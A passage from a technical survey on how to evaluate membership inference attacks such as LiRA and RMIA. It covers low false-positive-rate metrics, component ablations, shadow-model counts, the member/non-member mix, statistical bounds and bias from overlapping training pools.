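| Jayaraman and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 76.9% |
| Song and Mittal | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 70.1% |
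| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The table leaves out the attack of Ye and colleagues, which cannot reach an FPR of 0.1% with 256 models. Its balanced accuracy was 60.3% on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, LiRA's 8.4% TPR amounts to about 2,100 of 25,000 members, with 25 false positives. The loss attack found no members at the same FPR, yet its balanced accuracy is only 4.4 percentage points lower. The two measures rank the earlier attacks in nearly opposite order. The attack of Long and colleagues has the worst balanced accuracy on both datasets, but the best TPR of the earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. The three attacks that apply a separate standard to each record all find more members at this FPR than the four that don't.

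Carlini and colleagues describe LiRA as ten times more powerful than earlier attacks at low FPRs, which is a fair summary of a range of results. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found a little under four times as many members as the best earlier attack on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At 0.001%, it found about 22 times as many on CIFAR-10 (2.2% against 0.1%) and 12 times as many on CIFAR-100. The advantage on text was small. On a small GPT-2 language model that they trained on WikiText-103, LiRA found 1.4% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, and the attack of Watson and colleagues found 1.1%.

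Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found a somewhat higher TPR than the original on CIFAR-10 (10.3%) and a clearly lower one on CIFAR-100 (15.8%). Their tests supported the original's general findings, but a single published TPR for LiRA shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the dataset.

### What each component adds

LiRA combines several ideas, most of them from earlier attacks. Carlini and colleagues started with the loss attack and added the components one at a time, measuring the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% after each.

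| Added in this order | Online, CIFAR-10 | Online, CIFAR-100 | Offline, CIFAR-10 | Offline, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Logit scaling | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 14.7% |
| Gaussian likelihood | 5.6% | 24.1% | 4.7% | 18.9% |
| Queries on flipped and shifted copies | 8.4% | 27.6% | 7.1% | 22.3% |

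The record-by-record comparison with shadow models is essential. Without it, adding logit scaling and extra queries to the loss attack raised the TPR only to 0.1%, no better than guessing at an FPR of 0.1%.

The other rows are harder to interpret, because the effect of a component depends on which others are already in use. In the online attack, logit scaling alone cut the TPR on CIFAR-100 from 7.4% to 2.8%. The researchers report that fitting Gaussians without logit scaling often hurts too. The two components need to be used together, so the table doesn't show that logit scaling is worthless or that the Gaussians account for all of the improvement.

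Most of the benefit from extra queries comes from the first one. On CIFAR-10, the TPR was 5.6% with the original image alone, 7.5% with its mirror image added, and 8.4% with either 18 versions or all 162 possible versions.

Some of these components matter much less outside the original setting. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, attacked image models pre-trained on a large dataset and then adapted to a small one. When only the last layer was retrained, extra queries barely improved the attacks.

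Carlini and colleagues found that logit scaling made no difference to the TPR in their experiment on WikiText, a text dataset. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on different outputs of a language model with 140 million parameters. The AUC was 0.678 with the loss and 0.576 with the model's average logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities).

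The recipe can also miss much of a model's memorization when an evaluator applies it to text unchanged. A language model has a separate loss for every token (a word or part of a word), and these losses are correlated. Averaging them into one number per record discards that structure. Rossi and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian to the whole list of token losses, with one shared estimate of the variances and correlations for IN and OUT models. In the most favourable case, this uncovered 87.5 times as much memorization as plain LiRA at an FPR of 0.01%.

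### How many shadow models LiRA needs

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models in their main experiments, but their tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that fewer would have been enough. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% improved only slowly beyond 64 models but dropped quickly with fewer than 64.

The weak point is the estimate of the standard deviations. With 16 shadow models, the attacker estimates each one from eight outputs. If the attacker estimates the OUT standard deviation of the odd photograph as 1 when it is really 2, the photograph's score rises from 28 to about 163,000. An error like this puts a non-member at the top of the ranking, and at an FPR of 0.1% a few dozen such non-members are enough to sharply lower the true-positive rate.

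The remedy is to estimate the means separately for each record but use one standard deviation for all records in IN models and another for all records in OUT models. With this change, the attack with 16 shadow models performed nearly as well as the full attack. At 1,024 models, however, the change lowered the TPR slightly, from 8.4% to 7.9%.

Later work in other settings gives similar numbers, with some disagreement about where adding models stops helping. Bai and colleagues found that LiRA's results were stable from 64 models onwards. Hayes and colleagues found that going from 8 to 64 models raised the AUC by 7.6%, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%, so they settled on 128. However, the AUC may level off before the TPR at very low FPRs does. At an FPR of 0.01%, Rossi and colleagues found that plain LiRA on a language model stopped improving at 32 shadow models, while their versions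 that use every token's loss kept improving.

*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) ran LiRA with 8, 16, 32 and 64 models and found, by contrast, that TPR grew roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of models added about the same amount. Extrapolating this curve predicts a TPR about 17% higher with 256 models than with 128. That prediction may be too high, since the curve was fitted to the range in which Carlini and colleagues also saw rapid gains.

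With very few shadow models, LiRA is a poor choice. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that an attack using no shadow models outperformed offline LiRA in that situation. Hayes and colleagues tested online LiRA against RMIA, the attack Zarifzadeh and colleagues propose, which compares each record with others from the same population. RMIA had the higher AUC with four models (0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA had the higher AUC with 64 (0.678 against 0.658).

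### What later researchers took over

The TPR at low FPR had become a common metric by 2025–2026. *BudgetLeak* (2025), which attacks language models that look up documents before answering, calls it widely used and reports it at an FPR of 0.1%. Rossi and colleagues describe their choice of 0.01% as standard practice in privacy auditing. Niu and colleagues report the TPR at 0.01% and at zero false positives. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, advises researchers to report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and also at 0.1% or lower if they have enough records.

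Later papers follow the rest of the reporting advice less closely. Bai and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues plot the full curves on logarithmic axes, but *BudgetLeak* and Niu and colleagues list only summary figures as their metrics. Some papers also still use the measures that Carlini and colleagues wanted to replace. *SoK* recommends the AUC and balanced accuracy alongside the TPR, and Hayes and colleagues keep the AUC as their main measure because it is easier to present than TPRs over a wide range of FPRs.

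Researchers have copied the experimental set-up at least as faithfully. Niu and colleagues split each dataset equally into members and non-members and train every shadow model on a random half of the dataset. They justify this as "the standard evaluation protocol", citing Carlini and colleagues. Hayes and colleagues do the same on a far larger scale, with training sets of up to 50 million texts drawn from pools of up to 100 million.

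The even split is practical because it gives each record as many IN models as OUT models. It also lets the evaluator treat each model in turn as the target and the others as its shadow models, as Bai and colleagues did in some of their tests. This way, 65 models yield 65 attacks with little more computation than one attack requires. Rossi and colleagues add that playing the security game literally, training a new model for each guess, would take far too many models.

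But LiRA does not require an even split. Carlini and colleagues attacked models that another developer had trained on 50,000 of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained their shadow models on random sets of 50,000 images, so each image had about 213 IN models and 43 OUT models. The attack still worked, although with so few OUT models they had to use a single standard deviation for all images.

Later work has copied other details in the same way. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues use 256 shadow models and 18 queries per image because Carlini et al. (2022) did, although they set out to make the evaluation more realistic. However, they object to setting the threshold from the target model's own scores, which they find in most existing work. Copying the number of shadow models is harmless, since using too many only adds computing time.

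The advice to use a strong attack is harder to follow now than in 2022, when it amounted to using LiRA. In the tests of Niu and colleagues on CIFAR-100, with 254 shadow models and an FPR of 0.01%, LiRA identified 11.6% of the members, RMIA 12.7% and their new attack 16.8%. But Bai and colleagues found that RMIA never beat LiRA on their pre-trained image models. An evaluator who wants the strongest available attack therefore has to try several on the model being tested.

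## Equal numbers of members and non-members, and how many are enough

Evaluators often call a test of a membership inference attack "balanced", or say that it uses equal numbers. They may mean any of four things:

- The evaluation set contains as many members as non-members.
- The target model's training set is as large as the held-out set.
- The attacker starts from even odds, because the challenger in the security game flips a fair coin.
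- The attacker has as much data as the target model's owner used for training.

The four conditions are easy to confuse because many experiments meet all of them at once. In *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (2021), Hui, Yang and colleagues trained a target model on 16,280 census records and a shadow model on another 16,280, then tested their attacks on all 32,560.

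Each condition can hold without the others. An evaluator who trains on 50,000 images and holds out 10,000 can still test the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Balanced accuracy gives members and non-members equal weight, whatever their numbers. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, 2025) found that, in the simple problem of estimating the mean of a Gaussian, an attacker can need more reference records than the training set contains to compete with a fully informed attacker. Giving the attacker as much data as the owner therefore has no special significance.

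### Accuracy, precision and F1 depend on the mix

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are each split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Many early evaluators trained the target model on all the training images and used the test images as non-members, so their evaluation sets had five members for every non-member. On such a set, an attack that labels every image a member has 83.3% accuracy, 83.3% precision and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 90.9%.

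*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) shows how misleading this can be. At the 5:1 ratio, its attacks on three CIFAR-100 models reached accuracies of 82.6%, 79.1% and 87.7%. The first two are lower than the accuracy of labeling every example a member. The attacks also wrongly labeled 39%, 64% and 65% of the non-members as members. Earlier papers had not reported false-positive rates.

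For the second model, Rezaei and Liu then kept the attack the same and changed only the mix of records in the evaluation set. The accuracy at 1:5 and the F1 scores below follow from the rates they published.

| Members to non-members | TPR (recall) | FPR | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | F1 if every record is called a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 87.9% | 64.5% | 79.1% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
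| 1:1 | 87.4% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 57.7% | 69.5% | 66.7% |
| 1:5 | 87.8% | 64.4% | 44.4% | 21.4% | 34.4% | 28.6% |

The attack is equally good in all three rows, but its precision falls from 87.3% to 21.4%. The attacker correctly classifies about 88% of members and 36% of non-members, and accuracy is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of examples in each group. Adding non-members therefore lowers accuracy towards 36%.

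In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) started with equal numbers of members and non-members, then removed members from the evaluation set. As non-members became more common, the accuracy of the loss attack rose sharply, but its precision at a given recall got worse. They attribute the rise to the threshold that maximizes accuracy, which in effect turns the attack into a detector of non-members. They also tested a calibrated attack, which subtracts from each record's score its average score in models not trained on it. With equal numbers on CIFAR-10, calibration lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 65.7%. When members were scarce, however, the calibrated attack could still identify a few of them with high precision, and the ordinary loss attack could not.

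F1 scores are just as hard to compare across papers. Hui and colleagues used F1 as their main measure. With equal numbers of member and non-member census records, their attack scored 64.2%, less than the 66.7% for calling every record a member. The attack may still be informative, since calling every record a member gives a high F1 when members are common. On CIFAR-100 they also tested up to 39 non-members per member. The F1 of earlier attacks fell below 50% once the ratio passed 10, while theirs was still 57.5% at 39. That is a much better result than 64.2% at equal numbers, because calling every record a member would score only 4.9% at that ratio. An F1 of 57.5% there also implies an FPR of no more than about 4%.

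Rezaei and Liu kept the 5:1 ratio of members to non-members in their own tests, since most papers used it and nobody knows the true ratio, but they reported balanced accuracy and the FPR. They did not conclude that everyone should use equal numbers. Their approach seems reasonable, since an evaluator with 50,000 members and 10,000 non-members doesn't have to throw away 40,000 members to get a fair comparison.

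### TPR and FPR do not depend on the mix

*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) specifies an evaluation set with equal numbers of members and non-members, as is typical of recent work. The TPR and the FPR don't require equal numbers, because each is computed from only one group and so doesn't depend on the mix. In the table above, both rates stay within half a percentage point while the ratio of members to non-members changes by a factor of 25.

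Equal numbers of members and non-members make random guessing score 50% on both accuracy and precision. Measuring the TPR at a low FPR doesn't require equal numbers, only enough records in each group, and additional non-members help.

This independence assumes that the attack scores each record separately, and a few attacks don't. Hui and colleagues move records between a suspect set and a set of known non-members and check whether the distance between the sets grows, so the result for one record can depend on the others in the batch. Golbari and colleagues score all candidates together by looking for the combination of records that best explains the model's weights. Adding non-members can change the scores that such attacks give to members, so an evaluator should report the ratio of members to non-members and preferably try several.

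### The lowest false-positive rate an evaluator can measure

A measured FPR is the number of false positives divided by the number of non-members, so it can change only in fixed steps. The table shows how many false positives an evaluator can allow at three common FPRs.

| Non-members | Errors allowed at 0.1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% | Smallest non-zero FPR | 95% upper bound after zero errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
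| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 25,000 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0.004% | 0.012% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.003% |
| 500,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 | 0.0002% | 0.0006% |

Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members in each CIFAR experiment. An FPR of 0.001% would be a quarter of a false positive, so it allows none. Their ImageNet and WikiText experiments each held out about half a million records, so the same rate allows about five false positives.

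An attack that produces no false positives in an evaluation may still have a nonzero FPR. If the true rate is F, the chance that N independent non-members produce no false positives is (1 − F)^N, which drops to 5% when F is about 3/N. An evaluator who finds no false positives among 25,000 non-members can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 0.012%, which is twelve times the 0.001% they might have hoped to claim.

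Evaluators usually choose the strictest threshold after seeing the test results, and set it at the score of the highest-scoring non-member. The upper bound still holds in that case. Over many such tests, the true FPR of this threshold averages 1/(N + 1), or 0.004% with 25,000 non-members. The "TPR at 0% FPR" that some papers report is therefore the TPR at a small unknown FPR, which on average falls as the evaluator adds non-members.

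Golbari and colleagues expected the TPR at 0% FPR to be unaffected by the number of non-members. Their own results on CIFAR-10 suggest otherwise:

| Non-members tested | Their attack, zero errors | Their attack, 0.01% FPR | LiRA, zero errors | LiRA, 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5,500 | 2.26% | too few to measure | | |
| 55,000 | 1.41% | 2.76% | 0.17% | 0.55% |
| 225,000 | 0.54% | 3.00% | 0.11% | 0.54% |

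The TPR at an FPR of 0.01% hardly changes between the last two rows, as expected, but the TPR at zero false positives falls by more than half for their attack and by a third for LiRA. The rows also differ in the kind of non-member, because most of the extra non-members came from another image collection. But that difference would probably have changed the TPR at 0.01% too.

They also offer an explanation for why their attack did better at an FPR of 0.01% after they raised the number of non-members from 25,000 to 55,000. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of small images, the TPR rose from 3.67% to 5.19%. They argue that the larger set allows five false positives and the smaller one only two. However, the larger set also contains more images that can become false positives, so the allowed rates are nearly the same: 0.008% (two in 25,000) and 0.009% (five in 55,000). The increase probably has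 more to do with the attack's joint scoring, or with chance, since two or three images decide where the threshold falls.

### Why extra non-members help

Sampling error affects the TPR at a fixed FPR in two ways. An example is a single run of LiRA on CIFAR-10 with 25,000 members, 25,000 non-members and a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%.

Because the members are a sample, the TPR has a standard error of √(0.084 × 0.916 / 25,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the 25 or so highest-scoring non-members. A count of 25 has a standard deviation of about 5, so the true FPR at that threshold could easily be a fifth higher or lower than 0.1%. LiRA's TPR rose from 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001% to 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, so it grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the FPR. A 20% error in the FPR therefore changes the TPR by about 6% of its value, or 0.5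 percentage points.

The threshold therefore contributes nearly three times as much error as the sample of members. Four times as many non-members would cut the total error from about 0.5 points to 0.3, while four times as many members would barely reduce it. So when evaluators can get extra non-members from the same source as the members, discarding them to keep the numbers equal makes the result less precise. Watson and colleagues did something like this when they tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million images. This was harmless for the AUC and accuracy figures they tabulated, but 10,000 non-members would give only ten false positives at an FPR of 0.1%.

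By the same reasoning, the standard CIFAR split makes estimates at low FPRs less precise because it has only 10,000 non-members, not because of its 5:1 ratio of members to non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, 10,000 non-members allow ten false positives, compared with 25 if the evaluator holds out half of the training images.

### Repeated runs

Carlini and colleagues ran each CIFAR attack ten times, which gave 250,000 tests of non-members per attack. An evaluator who pools these tests under one threshold can allow two false positives at an FPR of 0.001%.

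These tests are not independent, because all ten runs use the same 50,000 images. Each image is a non-member in about five runs and can be a false positive in all five, for instance if the same shadow models underestimate how much the outputs on it vary. The usual statistical correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per image and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 5, the 250,000 tests are equivalent to about 139,000 independent tests if the correlation is 0.2, and about 83,000 if it is 0.5. If the results for an image were always the same, they would be equivalent to 50,000, one per image. Pooling also raises the separate question of what a score averaged over several models measures.

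The alternative is to find the TPR at zero false positives in each run and average the ten values. The average is a steadier estimate of the TPR at zero false positives in 25,000 non-members, but it doesn't show how the attack performs at a lower FPR.

Repetition is still worthwhile because training the same model twice gives different results, and the counts from one model don't show how much they vary. Golbari and colleagues report standard errors for their attack, which found 14.86% ± 0.40 of CIFAR-100 members at an FPR of 0.01% and 5.26% ± 1.01 at zero false positives. The standard error relative to the TPR is about seven times larger at zero false positives than at an FPR of 0.01%.

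### Evaluation sets of a few hundred records

A few hundred records are enough to show large differences at moderate FPRs. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) compared several attacks on 500 members and 500 non-members from a dataset of shopping records. At an FPR of about 5%, or 25 false positives, an attack with a separate threshold for each record found 20.4% of the members, and a version of the older shadow-model attack found 6.6%. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference of 69 members out of 500.

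A third attack, which uses models trained to imitate the target model's outputs, found 18.0% of the members. The evidence that the attack with a separate threshold for each record is better than this one is much weaker. The two attacks disagreed on 104 of the 500 members, of which the per-record attack correctly identified 58 and the third attack 46. Tossing a fair coin 104 times would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Comparing the attacks record by record is a better test than checking whether their intervals overlap, because both attacks faced the same easy and hard records.

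500 non-members are too few to measure an FPR of 0.1%. The expected number of false positives is only 0.5, and an attack that produces none could still have a true FPR of 0.6%. Suppose an attack flags 60 of 300 members and none of 300 non-members. Its TPR is 20%, but the upper bound on its FPR is 1%, so the evaluator can claim that it flags members about 20 times as often as non-members. If a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, a flagged record is then about 95% likely to be a member. That would be a serious finding, but 300 non-members are too few to support a claim of "20% TPR at 0% FPR".

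Some datasets are even smaller. The smallest one that Watson and colleagues used has 155 records of hepatitis patients, so there were at most 77 non-members and the FPR moved in steps of at least 1.3%. Calibration raised the AUC of the loss attack on this dataset from 0.514 to 0.558, with a standard deviation of up to 0.034 across five random splits. This is modest evidence that calibration improves the attack, but it doesn't show whether calibration helps at low FPRs.

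### A different limit: the number of shadow models

Ye and colleagues also describe a limit on how low an FPR some attackers can aim for, which doesn't depend on the size of the evaluation set. Their attacker trains N shadow models without the record in question and measures each model's loss on it. To aim for an FPR of 5%, the attacker picks the loss that only 5% of these models fall below, and labels the record a member if the target model's loss is lower still. The strictest threshold the attacker can take from the observed losses is the lowest one, so aiming for an FPR below about 1/N would require a threshold lower than any observed loss.

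If the record is a non-member, the target is one more model that was not trained on it, so its loss is as likely as any other model's to be the lowest of the N + 1 losses. With 256 shadow models, about one non-member in 257 passes the strictest test by chance, or about 97 out of 25,000. All 97 get the top score, so no threshold can separate them. The lower limit on the false-positive rate is 0.1% with the 999 models that Ye and colleagues trained for most of their shopping data experiments, 0.25% with 399 models, 3.4% with 29 and 6.7% with 15.

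Adding test records does not make up for having too few shadow models, or vice versa. An evaluator with 25,000 non-members can measure an FPR of 0.1% quite well, but an attacker who has 256 shadow models and uses only the observed losses cannot get below 0.4%. An attacker with 999 shadow models can aim for 0.1%, but an evaluator with 500 non-members cannot check whether the attacker achieved it.

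Attackers try to get around the limit by smoothing the losses. Ye and colleagues tried four methods and kept whichever gave the best attack in each experiment. One draws straight lines between neighbouring losses. By their formula, the threshold never goes below the lowest observed loss, so the attack's actual FPR probably doesn't go much below 1/N either, whatever rate the attacker aims for. Another fits a Gaussian after logit scaling, as LiRA does, which can give stricter thresholds. The other two combine these by taking the stricter threshold or averaging the two estimates.

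### Choosing the rate to report

*SoK* calls for enough members and non-members "to support the claimed operating point" but gives no figure. A workable rule is to report the TPR only at FPRs that allow at least ten false positives, that is, at FPRs no lower than 10/N for N non-members. Taub and colleagues stopped at an FPR of 0.1% with 10,000 non-members, which allows exactly ten. The table shows how precisely the true FPR can be estimated from different numbers of false positives, and how many non-members each number requires.

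| False positives | 95% interval for the true FPR, as a multiple of the measured one | Non-members needed at 0.1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 25 | 0.65 to 1.5 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

The minimum of ten false positives is a judgement call. It fixes the FPR to within a factor of about two, which is enough to distinguish an attack that finds 8% of members from one that finds 2%. To separate two attacks whose TPRs differ by a tenth, 100 false positives would be a safer minimum. With a minimum of ten, the 25,000 non-members of a CIFAR experiment support an FPR of 0.04% or higher, but not the 0.01% that many recent papers report, which corresponds to two false positives.

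The evaluator should choose among the permitted FPRs according to the claim they want to make. If an attack finds one member in ten, being 99% certain that a flagged example is a member requires an FPR of about 0.1%, and therefore at least 10,000 non-members. With only 2,000 non-members, the lowest permitted FPR is 0.5%, so the evaluator has to make a weaker claim.

Publishing the counts lets readers work out the uncertainty. For a single LiRA run on CIFAR-10, a full report might give 2,100 of 25,000 members correctly identified (8.4%, 95% interval 8.1% to 8.7%) and 25 of 25,000 non-members wrongly flagged (0.1%, 95% interval 0.065% to 0.15%). These intervals apply only to the threshold used and leave out variation between training runs, so the evaluator should also report the spread over several models. If there are no false positives, "none of 25,000, so below 0.012%" is more informative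 than "0%". For an attack that relies on observed losses, the evaluator should also state the number of shadow models, since a TPR at 0.1% FPR means little unless there are about 1,000 of them.

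## How the data are divided between training and held-out sets

An evaluator with a fixed data pool has to hold some records out of training to serve as non-members. An even split of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, for example, leaves 25,000 for training. A developer who wanted an accurate classifier would use all 50,000, so the evaluator is testing a model that nobody would deploy and that probably leaks more about its training data.

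The split also affects the shadow models. If all their training sets come from one pool, larger sets have more records in common. The models then behave more alike than models trained on independent data, which makes members easier to detect.

### Fewer training records, more overfitting

Watson and colleagues trained models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 images and attacked each one with the loss attack, their calibrated version of it, and the gap attack, which classifies a record as a member if the model predicts its label correctly. The AUC and accuracy of all three attacks rose as the training set shrank. They attribute this to overfitting, since a model trained on fewer examples does worse on unseen records but still fits its training records closely.

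The gap attack's TPR is the model's accuracy on training records and its FPR is the model's accuracy on unseen ones, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2. Watson and colleagues report average training and test accuracies of 94.6% and 74.0% for their CIFAR-10 models, for which the formula gives 60.3%. They measured 60.2% against models trained with data augmentation (randomly altered copies of each image). If a smaller training set increases overfitting and widens the gap between training and test accuracy by 10 percentage points, the attack's balanced accuracy rises by 5 points.

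Evaluators often divide the data more than once. Watson and colleagues first set aside a public set for the attacker, then trained the target model on half of the remaining data, which was less than half of the total.

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied how the number of training examples per class affects the vulnerability of image classifiers that are pre-trained on a large general dataset and then adapted to a small sensitive one. In a simplified mathematical model of the attack, they proved that vulnerability to both LiRA and RMIA follows a power law, for the average record and for the worst case, so each doubling of the examples per class cuts vulnerability by the same proportion. Their experiments on many datasets of different sizes confirmed the law for the average record, with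 vulnerability measured as the TPR at a fixed low FPR.

A toy example shows how a power law can arise. Suppose a model stores the average of the S training records in each class. Adding one record moves the average by 1/S of the record's distance from it. The average also varies between random training sets by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The ratio of the record's effect to this variation therefore shrinks as 1/√S, so quadrupling the class size halves it. Once the ratio is small, the gap between TPR and FPR shrinks at the same rate.

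In the toy example, training on the whole pool instead of half would reduce that excess by about 30%. A network trained from scratch could behave quite differently. Still, an even split leaves 2,500 training images per class on CIFAR-10 and 250 on CIFAR-100, which may be one reason LiRA finds many more members on CIFAR-100.

### Uneven splits

In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, Yuan and Zhang (2022) tried holding out less data to leave more for training. They used an image classifier that they had pruned by deleting 70% of its weights and then training the rest a little further. They gave half of CIFAR-10 to the attacker and divided the other half between training, testing and a small validation set for deciding when to stop training. The image counts below assume that they used all 60,000 images.

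| Training / test / validation | Training images | Test images (non-members) | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 13,500 | 13,500 | 75.5% |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 15,000 | 12,000 | 72.7% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 71.6% |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 21,000 | 6,000 | 72.7% |

Yuan and Zhang conclude that an uneven split may slightly weaken the attack but that the risk remains high. The direction of the change fits the overfitting explanation, but the pattern doesn't fit it very well, because the first 1,500 extra training images account for the whole drop and the next 6,000 make no difference. They ran each experiment only once, so a good part of the drop could be chance. They also report no TPR at a low FPR for these splits, so it is unclear how the split affects the records most at risk.

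Another way to get a larger training set is to enlarge the pool. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* adds CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images to the pool to reduce overfitting. Splitting the resulting 60,000 images evenly gives each model 30,000 to train on, instead of the usual 25,000.

Carlini and colleagues departed furthest from the even split when they attacked models that another developer had trained on all 50,000 official training images. They wanted to make sure that their own models weren't unusually private or leaky by accident. This left only the 10,000 official test images as non-members. They also trained their shadow models on 50,000 of the 60,000 images, so each image had about 213 IN models but only 43 OUT models.

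This split leaves few OUT models for each image. A standard deviation estimated from 43 models is typically off by about 11%, compared with 6% for 128 models. Getting 128 OUT models for every image would require training 768 shadow models, three times as many. An evaluator could instead use one standard deviation for all images, as Carlini and colleagues did.

Their TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 5% against a ResNet-34, lower than the 8.4% in their main experiment. A larger training set should lower the TPR, but the architecture, the training code and the method of estimating the standard deviation also changed, so the comparison is only weak evidence that training set size caused the drop.

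### How a fixed pool inflates the measured risk

When an evaluator draws random halves of 50,000 images as training sets, any two of them share about 12,500 images. Two independent samples of 25,000 from all the photographs in the world would share almost none. If every model trains on the entire pool, the training sets are identical, and the models differ only because of randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

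Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that this overlap biases the results of attacks that use shadow models. They start from a classic formula in survey statistics. For training sets of N records drawn without replacement from a pool of N₊, the variance of a statistic is roughly

variance with independent training sets × (1 − N/N₊).

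With an even split, the shadow models' outputs on a record vary about half as much as they should. LiRA depends on how far apart the IN and OUT outputs are relative to their spread, so the smaller spread makes the record look easier to identify.

If the IN and OUT outputs both follow Gaussian distributions, an attacker who applies a threshold to them has an AUC of

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

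where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. Take a record for which the fraction in brackets is 0.5 with independent training sets. The true AUC is Φ(0.5), or 69%. With an even split, both variances are halved, which divides the denominator by √2 and raises the fraction to 0.71. The measured AUC is Φ(0.71), or 76%.

The table extends this example to other splits and to the TPR at a low FPR. The calculations assume that the IN and OUT variances are equal and that all of the variation comes from the choice of training set. The training set stays the same size from row to row, while the pool it is drawn from shrinks.

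| Share of the pool in each training set | Variance factor | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 69% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 70% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 76% | 1.8% |
| 83% (50,000 of 60,000) | 0.17 | 89% | 8.7% |

At an even split, the TPR doubles while the AUC rises by seven points, so the TPR, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, is more sensitive to this bias. The last row is a worst case, but it shows a problem with more realistic splits. Training on 50,000 of 60,000 images gives a model closer to one a developer would deploy, but it also gives the shadow models the least variety.

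### Two corrections

The simple correction divides the observed variances by the factor f = 1 − N/N₊. The outputs of the target models also vary too little, because these models come from the same pool, so the evaluator has to correct them. Jälkö and colleagues move each target output away from the mean of its true group, IN or OUT, by dividing its distance from that mean by √f. An attacker couldn't do this, because it requires knowing whether the record is a member. The evaluator knows this and uses the step only to estimate what the results would have been with independent training sets.

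The unusual truck photograph in the LiRA example has an IN mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1, an OUT mean of −3 and standard deviation of 2, and a target output of 2. If those figures came from an even split and the photograph is a member, the corrected standard deviations are 1.41 and 2.83, and the target output falls from 2 to 1.59. The LiRA score then drops from 27.6 to 4.5. An attacker who began with even odds would be 82% sure that the photograph is a member, instead of 96.5%.

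The simple correction goes too far if some of the variation has nothing to do with the choice of training set. Random starting weights, for example, vary as much in a small pool as in a large one. Jälkö and colleagues therefore propose a decomposed correction, which splits the observed variance into two parts:

observed variance = f × (variance from the choice of training set) + (remaining variance).

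The evaluator runs the experiment with two pool sizes, keeping the training set the same size. Comparing the results separates the variance caused by the choice of training set from the remaining variance. Suppose the variance of a record's outputs is 1.4 when each training set is 10% of the pool (f = 0.9) and 1.0 when it is 50% (f = 0.5). The variance from the choice of training set is (1.4 − 1.0) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.0, and the remaining variance is 0.5. With independent training sets, the total variance would be 1.5, whereas the simple correction applied to the even split gives 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.0.

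To test the corrections, Jälkö and colleagues needed a reference value free of the bias. For each of 100 records, they trained models with and without the record and drew the rest of each training set from a much larger dataset. They did this with 1,000 training examples for TabPFN, a pre-trained network that reads a table as input and then makes predictions about it, which they applied to census records. They also did it with 1,000 training examples for an image model whose last layer they retrained on pictures of tissue samples.

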